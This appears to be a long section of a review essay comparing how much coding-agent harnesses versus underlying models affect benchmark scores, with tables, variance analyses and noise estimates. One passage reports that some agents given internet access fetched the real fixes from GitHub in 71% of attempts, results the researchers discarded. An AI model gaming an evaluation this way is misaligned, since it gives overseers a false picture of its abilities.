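If harness engineering reliably raised scores, a harness under active development should score higher over time. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested this with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding harness. They kept the model fixed and ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The solve rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend (rank correlation with release order 0.21, p = 0.23). One of the earliest releases had the highest rate, 39%. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

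Solve rates did vary among individual releases, from 23% to 39%, but much of this variation could be noise. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks. With that much noise, the solve rates of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 percentage points.

The study shows that months of work on one harness made little difference to one model's score. It doesn't show that other designs would perform the same, or that Qwen Code is no better than a minimal loop. The ten-minute limit per task may also have lowered the scores of later releases, which took more steps. The developers may have been improving features that bug-fixing tasks don't measure.

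### Whether stronger models need less harness

Anthropic has described removing parts of its own harnesses as its models improved. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. One such limitation was "context anxiety", Anthropic's term for some models' tendency to wrap up work too early as they near what they take to be their context limit. BestHub's *How Anthropic's Harness Keeps Long‑Running AI Agents on Track* reports that an early version of the company's harness for building applications divided the work into short sprints. Anthropic dropped the sprints for Claude Opus 4.6, which then worked continuously for about four hours, but kept a separate evaluator, which still caught faults such as incomplete audio controls.

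Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a larger cut. The company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models and says this caused no loss on its coding evaluations. These cases weaken Zhang and colleagues' reply that Claude Code's developers have redesigned components rather than removing them. However, they are a vendor's account of its own products, and deleting most of a prompt is itself a harness change, so the harness still mattered if the old instructions were restricting the newer models.

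A more direct comparison uses results from Ramp, a financial software company that ran current models both in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) plots the change in score against a general index of intelligence for 13 of the models. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.4% of tasks in its native harness and 73.0% in the generic one, while the much weaker GPT-6 Luna fell from 52.4% to 42.6%.

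Stronger models tended to lose less, but the evidence is weak. The index explains only about 30% of the variation (R² = 0.304), and the p-value is 0.051. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly equal index scores, 42 and 41, yet Terra lost 9.8 points in the generic harness and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The two models that held up best, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, both come from Anthropic, so the pattern could reflect differences between developers.

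Liu and Han provide better evidence because they repeated many of their runs. On the 45 hardest tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent (37 solved) as in two full products, Claude Code (36 or 37) and OpenCode (38). On the easier tasks, Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% depending on the harness, while the weaker Qwen3.8-27B ranged from 70.1% to 79.3%.

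The stronger model's score varied much less across harnesses, but a model close to 100% has little room to vary. The difference between the models almost disappears when measured by failures, since each failed 40% to 45% more often in its worst harness than in its best. The figure for Opus 5.5 is imprecise because it compares roughly 27 failures with 19. A third model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was weaker than Opus but scored almost the same in all three harnesses on the easier tasks, which doesn't fit a simple rule that weaker models need more help from the harness.

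Training a model as an agent can also make it more dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a related finding from the benchmark AgencyBench that proprietary models perform best in their developers' systems. Opus 4.7 was an exception on Agents' Last Exam, where it passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another company's harness. A model may therefore need fewer instructions and tools than before but still work best with those used in its training.

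### How the range of models changes the answer

The model accounted for 3% of the variance in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and for 88% in Bulut's analysis of Terminal-Bench. Both figures can be correct, because the model's share of the variance depends on how much the models in the sample differ.

Zhang and colleagues used closely matched models, and the variance in scores was 0.6 from the model, 16.7 from the harness and 1.8 from interaction and noise. The variance across the 14 models in Agents' Last Exam is 21.8. Substituting that figure for 0.6 raises the model's share from 3% to 54% and lowers the harness's from 88% to 41%, although the harnesses affect the score as much as before.

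When the range of models is narrower, the choice of model explains less of the difference in scores. The three best models in OpenClaw were 6.0 points apart, less than the 7.2 points that separated three harnesses running Opus 4.7. Someone choosing among those three models would have at least as much reason to compare harnesses. The SWE-bench Verified runs cover almost three years of model releases, so they are much better suited to studying why scores have risen since 2023 than to choosing between two current models. The range of harnesses matters in the same way. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two similar loops, which is one reason the harness explained so little in their study.

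Comparing effects in points avoids much of this problem. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, reports results for ten models in five harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. These gaps are similar to the gains in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, while the 4.9 and 7.2 points in Agents' Last Exam are somewhat smaller. Harness effects of this size can easily reorder models of similar strength, but they would rarely lift the weakest of the 14 models in Agents' Last Exam to the level of the strongest.

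## Third view: only the pair of model and harness has a score

The third view is that a model and a harness often don't have separate effects that researchers can estimate and compare, although the first two views assume they do. A benchmark measures the pair's score, B(M, H). If a harness helps one model and hurts another, its average effect combines a gain and a loss, and may not describe any system that anyone uses.

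Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, report some of the clearest evidence for this view. They ran four models in four general-purpose harnesses, with the same tasks, tool permissions and resource limits, and made four attempts at every task. The table gives the average percentage solved on 45 coding tasks from SWE-bench, with row and column means added:

| | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | Mean |
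|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 33.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 44.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| Mean | 23.2 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 26.0 | 32.4 |

In Codex CLI, DeepSeek scores highest and Kimi lowest. In OpenCode, MiniMax scores highest, 30 points ahead of DeepSeek, and Kimi comes second. Moving from Codex CLI to OpenCode raises Kimi's score by 38 points and lowers Qwen's by 4. The variance in the table is 63 for the model, 62 for the harness and 60 for interaction plus noise. Each score averages 180 attempts, and rerun noise can account for at most about a fifth of the 60.

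Even the pair's score depends on the kind of task. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, MiniMax scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and 21.0% in OpenCode, while on SWE-bench the order of the two harnesses was reversed.

The pair term was much smaller in the item response analyses behind the second view, at 4% to 9% of the variance in ability, partly because those leaderboards include models of very different strength. Some apparent reversals are also noise. *MedicalHarness* (2026) found that the best harness for medical tasks differed between models, but it was clearly ahead of the second-best in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task environment.

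### The GAIA experiment

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a preregistered experiment by Jason Starace, directly tested whether harness effects differ between models. Five models each attempted 139 questions, 53 at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2, three times in each of three harnesses. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. Planner-Actor-Rater assigns planning, acting and reviewing to separate roles. Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out.

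At Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater, which is the 28-point gap mentioned earlier. These figures exclude attempts affected by a fault in the provider's web-fetching service. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the largest gap between Opus's harnesses at Level 2 is 14 points.

Starace then compared a regression that gave each harness the same effect on every model with one that let the effect vary by model. The second fitted significantly better (p < 0.0001), with or without the faulty attempts. This is good evidence that model and harness interact, although it doesn't show that the interaction is larger than the main effects.

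Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the faulty attempts excluded, the Level 1 results fit this prediction for Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. The Level 2 results did not fit it, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28. *HarnessX* (2026), which automatically improved harnesses for several models, found a pattern closer to the prediction. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the small Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points and Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2.

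In the GAIA experiment, ReAct had a full web browser where the other two harnesses had web search, and it lacked their text editor, so the 28-point gap mixes the effect of the tools with that of the harness's structure. Comparing the two planning harnesses avoids this problem, and the choice of harness still affected the models differently. At Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% in planner-then-executor and 75.2% in Planner-Actor-Rater. At Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6% in planner-then-executor, clearly below its result in Planner-Actor-Rater. All the models ran with reasoning modes switched off, so the gaps may differ in normal use.

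### What the score is meant to measure

Which number to report depends on the claim it must support. The SWE-bench results for Kimi and DeepSeek show how much the choice can matter.

A company choosing a system to deploy needs B(M, H) for the pairs it could use, and doesn't need to divide the credit between model and harness. If its software is built around Codex CLI, DeepSeek is the better choice, by 36.1% to 10.6%.

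Determining which model is better in general requires averaging scores over harnesses and specifying which harnesses were used. Averaged over these four harnesses, DeepSeek still leads, 33.8% to 29.3%.

Someone asking how far a model's capability can be pushed needs its score in the best possible harness. Kimi leads here, by 48.9% to 36.1%. Any experiment gives only a lower bound on this score, since a better harness may exist. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with limited effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% with much more.

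In extreme cases, a score may carry no information about the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in its own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader was also at fault, because it checked the records' format but not their accuracy.

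The researchers then left those decisions to the model and compared its records with the true ones. Scores for eight models now ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test with seven of the models, changing only the harness or only the grader did not reveal these differences. *The Double Measurement Confound* proposes that a score can support a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark is meant to test. If the harness makes them, the evaluator should either hand them to the model or present the score as the whole system's. Meeting this condition is not sufficient, since a model can make every decision and still do badly because its tools don't suit it.

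### Generalizability theory

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a leaderboard supports each kind of claim. It uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring human behaviour.

When we rank models, the models are like students, the tasks are like their essays, and the harnesses are like the teachers who grade them. A strict teacher who takes five marks off every essay doesn't affect the ranking, but one who happens to like a particular student's style does. Having the same teacher grade more essays won't reduce that bias, but adding more teachers will.

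If every model attempts *t* tasks in each of *h* harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is:

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT / *t* + V_MH / *h* + V_E / (*t* × *h*))

V_M is the variance between models in their average ability across tasks and harnesses. V_MT is the variance from some models suiting some tasks, V_MH is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses, and V_E is the remaining noise. Reliability is the squared correlation between measured and true ability. At a reliability of 1, the measured differences between models match the true ones exactly.

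The formula omits the harness's main effect because that effect raises or lowers every model's score equally, which is true only if all the models run in the same harnesses. On a leaderboard where each developer picks a harness, the main effect becomes another source of error.

In a ranking of pairs, the harness's main effect and the interaction between model and harness both count as signal, because they are real differences between the systems being ranked. The same data can therefore give a reliable ranking of pairs but an unreliable ranking of models.

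For example, let V_M be 1 and V_MH be 0.5. Even with unlimited tasks, when the terms divided by *t* disappear, reliability with one harness can't exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. With three harnesses the limit is 1 / (1 + 0.5 / 3) = 0.86. The number of harnesses also matters with a realistic number of attempts. If V_MT is 1 and V_E is 3.3, then 150 tasks in one harness give a reliability of 0.65, while 50 tasks in three harnesses give 0.83 for the same number of attempts.

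Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how far two randomly chosen harnesses agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks:

agreement = (V_M + V_MT / *t*) / (V_M + V_MT / *t* + V_MH + V_E / *t*)

The model–task term counts towards agreement here because both harnesses use the same tasks. In the example, agreement with unlimited tasks is 0.67.

The researchers applied these formulas to 29,923 attempts on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for pairs, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Agreement between harnesses ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers.

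Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of the model ranking would rise by at most 0.097 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, could exceed 0.75 by adding tasks.

These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. On USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems, 13 models form only 14 model-harness pairs. Only one model ran in both harnesses, so the interaction between model and harness can barely be estimated there.

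Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that low reliability can also mean the models are close in ability. If V_M in the example fell from 1 to 0.25, the ceiling with one harness would drop from 0.67 to 0.33 with no change in the harnesses.

Using several benchmarks improves reliability more than adding tasks to one. For the same number of tasks, spreading them across all nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because some of the variance is specific to individual benchmarks. In a joint analysis of the benchmarks, the estimated variance was about 0.61 for the model, 0.13 for the part of the model–harness interaction that holds across benchmarks, 0.30 for the part specific to one benchmark, and 0.27 for differences in which benchmarks suit which models. Most of the model–harness interaction therefore doesn't carry over from one benchmark to another, much as MiniMax's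 best harness changed between SWE-bench and LOCA-Bench.

### Training a model inside a harness

Training is one source of interaction between model and harness. Developers often fine-tune open models on records of successful runs, and may collect all of those records in the same harness. The model can then learn that harness's conventions along with more general skills.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four fine-tuned models with the base models they came from, in four coding harnesses. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified solved by two of the fine-tuned models, both trained on records from OpenHands, an open-source harness:

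| | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius (from Qwen3-30B) | 49.7 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego (from Qwen3-32B) | 52.6 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 |

The loss of up to 29 points mentioned earlier is the Nebius model's drop from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. In the same study, SWE-Lego fell further, losing 44 points in OpenCode because it wrote tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most of its runs contained no valid action. This failure clearly belongs to the pair, since both the model and the harness worked elsewhere.

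Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between harnesses, but results for the base models weaken this claim. Qwen3-32B scored 21 points lower with mini-swe-agent than with OpenHands, a drop of almost three-quarters, while SWE-Lego, which was fine-tuned from it, dropped 15 points. The OpenHands scores for the fine-tuned models were taken from earlier reports, so some of the gaps may come from other differences in the test set-up.

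It is more useful to ask how much of the gain from training remains when the harness changes. Training improved the models, but much of the improvement depended on the harness. The Nebius model gained 24.5 points over its base in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, so its smallest gain was about a quarter of its largest. Of the four fine-tuned models, only SWE-Lego did worse than its base in the same harness, and only in OpenCode.

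The training method may matter too. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested this on machine-learning engineering, which is closer to research than fixing bugs is. In an unfamiliar harness, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to imitate recorded runs produced valid submissions only 17.7% of the time. A version trained with the paper's reinforcement-learning method reached 83.9% in the same harness.

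Training can also distort comparisons made in one standard harness. *CoTrace* (2026) trains a model and its harness together. In mini-swe-agent, the model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite before training and 24.7% after supervised fine-tuning. In the harness developed alongside it, the fine-tuned model solved 35.0%, and the number of runs that ended without any code change fell from 155 to 64. An evaluator who used only mini-swe-agent would conclude that training had damaged the model.

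Wider training can reduce this dependence, though the evidence is still limited. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned another model on 576 Claude Code runs that included explicit planning. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They describe planning as a skill that transfers, but the model gained most in the harness used for training.

### Whether separating the parts is artificial

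Every deployed agent combines a model with a harness, so one could argue that a model's average score over harnesses describes nothing real. This is true if the set of harnesses is arbitrary. But many decisions concern only the model or only the harness, and a score for the pair isn't enough to make them.

A company choosing a model to build on may replace its harness several times while keeping the model, so it needs to know which advantages are likely to last. Forecasters have a similar problem. If models and harnesses both improved over the same period, a trend in benchmark scores combines the two, and extending it assumes that both will keep improving at the same rate. Starace warns that this confusion carries over unnoticed into forecasts built on such scores.

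Separating the model's contribution from the harness's matters most in risk assessment. A developer that releases a model's weights can't control which harnesses other people will build around it, so a low score on a dangerous task in the developer's own harness is weak evidence of safety. The developer needs to know what the model could do in the best harness that someone might realistically build, and can only estimate this by trying several harnesses and improving them.

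These needs justify the separation only if the resulting estimates are meaningful, and there is some evidence that they predict results on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with rankings on four other agent benchmarks, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.789 for their estimates and 0.463 for models' ordinary mean scores. The estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and no single difference was statistically clear.

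Some strengths of a harness also carry over between models. In *When Agents Fail*, OpenCode had the best overall results for MiniMax and Kimi across six benchmarks, and came second to Codex CLI for Qwen. Each result is the share of the best observed score that the harness reached, counting only runs that ended properly. Choosing each model's harness from the other two models' results would have lost at most 2.7 points on this 100-point scale. A harness that *AutoSaddler* (2026) optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 also raised the weaker Haiku 4.5's score by 5.6 points.

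*Reinforcement Building* (2026) shows both the shared and the pair-specific effects on security tasks. A harness built for the model Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, about three-quarters of the 32.2 points that Gemma gained from a harness built for Gemma itself. The Muse-Glimmer harness lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points.

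## Does changing the harness matter more than running the same agent again?

Most published comparisons of harnesses run each model–harness pair only once. If one harness scores 3 points higher than another, the gap could come from the harness or from random variation between runs. Rerunning a pair with nothing changed shows how large a gap that variation alone can produce.

### How far scores move with nothing changed

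*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per setup. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. The standard deviation across identical runs was typically about 1.5 points.

Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Rounding and the way servers batch requests can still change a token, and one early change can alter the whole run. In two runs on the same Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote 93 identical tokens and then chose slightly different words. In one run it then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

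The size of this noise determines how many runs a comparison needs. If a single run has standard deviation σ, detecting a true gap of δ points four times in five takes about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs of each harness, where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% rate of false alarms and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With σ at 1.5, a 5-point gap needs two runs of each harness, a 2-point gap nine and a 1-point gap 36. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, mentions that Zhipu AI advertises a 2.4-point gain for its own harness over Claude Code with the same model. On a benchmark as noisy as SWE-bench Verified, confirming a gain of that size would take about seven runs of each.

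### Seven models in three production harnesses

Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran every model in at least one of these harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode have file-editing tools and long system prompts, and they automatically compact the history. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never shortens the history. Liu and Han dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks that needed a public web service and split the rest into the 45 hardest, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and the remaining 447. All seven models attempted the hard set and four attempted the larger one.

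The agents had no internet access except to call the model. In early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). They passed 96% of those attempts, compared with 71% of the attempts in which they never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all these results.

They then measured the flip rate, the share of tasks that the agent solves in one run but not in the other. On the hard set, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness, and 26% for a change of model. The rerun figure is close to the 12% that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found for Qwen Code. Agents also edited much the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

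But equal flip rates don't show that the harnesses are equally good. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* in one harness and *q* in the other. Two runs in different harnesses disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs in the same harness disagree with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), averaged over the two harnesses. The first probability is higher by (*p* − *q*)². A harness that raised the chance of success on every task by 10 percentage points would therefore add only one percentage point to the flip rate, far too little to notice on 45 tasks. The flip rates make it unlikely that any of these harnesses makes the agent reliably solve many tasks it would otherwise almost always fail, but a smaller advantage would show up only in the pass rates.

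The table gives the number of hard tasks solved out of 45, with one figure for each run:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
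| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness leads consistently. Averaged over the seven models, the largest gap between two harnesses is 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals exclude average gaps of more than 5 points. A single run can be misleading. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but each of the three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

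### Paired tests and statistical power

Liu and Han compared pairs of harnesses task by task. Only the tasks on which two harnesses disagree help to show which is better. With Claude Opus 5.5 on 391 tasks from the larger set, Claude Code solved 11 that mini-SWE-agent failed and failed 3 that mini-SWE-agent solved, a lead of 2.0 percentage points. If neither harness were better, each of these 14 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur 5.7% of the time (McNemar's exact test). That is just above the usual 5% threshold, and correcting for the three pairs of harnesses compared raises it to 17%.

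The same reasoning shows how large a gap must be for a test to detect it. Two runs on the 45 hard tasks typically differ on about six. If the same harness does better on all six, the p-value is 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.03, just low enough to count as significant, but five out of five gives 0.06. With so few differences, the test detects a true gap of 13 points only about half the time. On the larger set, where 445 tasks could be scored, two runs differ on about 62, and the test detects a gap of 5 points four times in five. Finding no difference for one model on the hard set is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

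The larger set gives tighter limits on the difference between harnesses. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For single models, the 90% interval excluded a gap of more than 5 points in 8 of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses. Even on 445 tasks, a single run could still give a misleading result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but the gap over both runs combined was 1.8 points and not significant.

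### Where the harness did make a difference

The two largest exceptions involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, its solve rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than those of the other two harnesses. This may be partly because OpenCode limits a single response to 32,000 tokens. The model's final response hit this limit in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Responses also hit the limit in 52 of Claude Code's attempts, but Claude Code prompts the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended at the limit.

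Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.076). In a separate test, giving OpenCode the continuation prompt that Claude Code uses made no detectable difference. If the limit is the main cause, most of the deficit comes from a default setting that users can change.

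The other exception favoured OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, it solved 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. The lead is 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23, but it is probably an overestimate because it is the largest of 21 gaps on that set. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. The first version of the paper did not include this model, and Dickson, reporting on that version, wrote that the only harness effect distinguishable from noise was a loss.

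### Other comparisons of coding harnesses

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 command-line tasks, once in each of three open-source harnesses. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The 95% interval for MiniMax's 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the experiment can't distinguish no effect from a very large one.

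*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared vendors' own harnesses with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 tasks from a private collection, running each model-harness pair twice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference was significant, although the interval for the Opus difference is wide, from −10.0 to +7.5 points.

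The average for Opus combines two opposite effects. Opus scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's harness on 61 tasks from real code repositories, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. These effects cancel almost exactly when weighted by the number of tasks. With equal numbers of each kind, Anthropic's harness would have led by about 7 points. When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels at random, a contrast this large appeared only 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses, so it could not show the same pattern.

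Dan, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026) ran three models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on a much larger set of 642 coding tasks. The best and worst harnesses were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but both models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference. For Inkling, a weaker model, the gap was 7.5 points. OpenCode solved 66 tasks that Pi failed, and Pi solved 18 that OpenCode failed, a split far too uneven to be chance.

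Dan and colleagues also report that the harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model only 2.7%. The 0.3% figure understates the harness's importance, because most of that variance comes from the task and from chance.

### Faulty connections to the benchmark

A harness also needs an adapter, the code that passes it the benchmark's tasks and collects its answers. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested the same model in the same harness, OpenClaw, with two adapters. The minimal adapter made the model write its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and then generated the patch automatically. In the current version of the paper, which averages three runs, the model scored 19.3% with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. Liu and Han cite 19.1% and 73.4%. With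 the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied to the code. Anyone who tested OpenClaw only with the minimal adapter would have concluded that it was a very poor harness.

Smaller faults of this kind are easy to miss. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one. The download fails without internet access, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode's score with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard set was 11 points lower. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of the test environments before they could install two of their harnesses.

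Some differences between harnesses remain even with good adapters. Using full adapters, Zheng and colleagues ran seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 tasks, three times each. The best and worst harnesses were 10.2 points apart with both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash. Rerun noise could explain only a point or two of a gap between three-run averages. Hermes Agent came first with all three models.

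Much of the spread comes from GenericAgent, a harness designed to save tokens, which was the cheapest and the least successful with every model. Without GenericAgent and a second harness derived from it, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points, still more than noise would explain.

### Differences in cost

Liu and Han found much clearer differences between harnesses in cost than in pass rates, though again only for some models. On the hard set, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3.2 times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over the two runs, it succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference well within the noise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

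The cost of an attempt depends on how much text the harness sends at each step and how many steps the model takes. Each step sends the system prompt and tool definitions, which total about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, along with a history that grows with each step. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took similar numbers of steps, so Claude Code's longer inputs made it nearly twice as expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104, so mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more despite its short prompt.

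Vats and Golev report a larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure is doubtful because Goose's total works out at only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which seems too few to include the instructions and history that a harness normally resends each time. Arjmandi's first version greatly overstated the neutral harness's token use by double-counting its cached input, which is text that the provider has recently processed and charges less for. In the corrected figures, the neutral harness is still 1.3 to 1.6 times as expensive per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times with GPT-5.5. However, 58 Opus runs left no record of their token use, so the true ratio for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness those tokens belong to.

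Caching can also produce real differences in cost. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) estimated that the same machine-learning job, run with the same model, cost $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of that gap came from differences in how much of the input the provider could serve from its cache.

### What this means for the three views

These studies show that a more elaborate coding product does not reliably solve more tasks. They also weaken some evidence in earlier sections. For instance, the gaps of 4.9 and 7.2 points between harnesses on Agents' Last Exam may be partly noise, because they come mostly from single runs. The exceptions fit the third view best, since OpenCode was clearly worse than its rivals with one model and better with another.

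The results do not contradict the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the two runs of each pair agreed too closely for noise to explain the gain from a minimal to a full harness. Their minimal harness was more limited than the products compared here, and all their harnesses stopped after 50 steps, while Liu and Han allowed 300. Although mini-SWE-agent is simple, its developers have refined it, so its success doesn't show that every bare loop would do as well.

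A harness may also matter more when the model runs short of context. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka changed only how a harness managed the text sent to the model. They report that with a tight context limit, the change raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a loose limit, results on SWE-bench Verified were close with and without the change. Most bug fixes fit within a current model's context, but a research task that runs for hours may not.

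## Do the findings from coding hold for research tasks that last hours?

An agent that fixes a bug can stop once the tests pass, but research rarely has such a clear end. There is usually a way to improve a result, so a research agent has to decide when to stop, remember what it has tried and avoid losing its best version. A harness can help with all three, so it might matter more in research than in coding.

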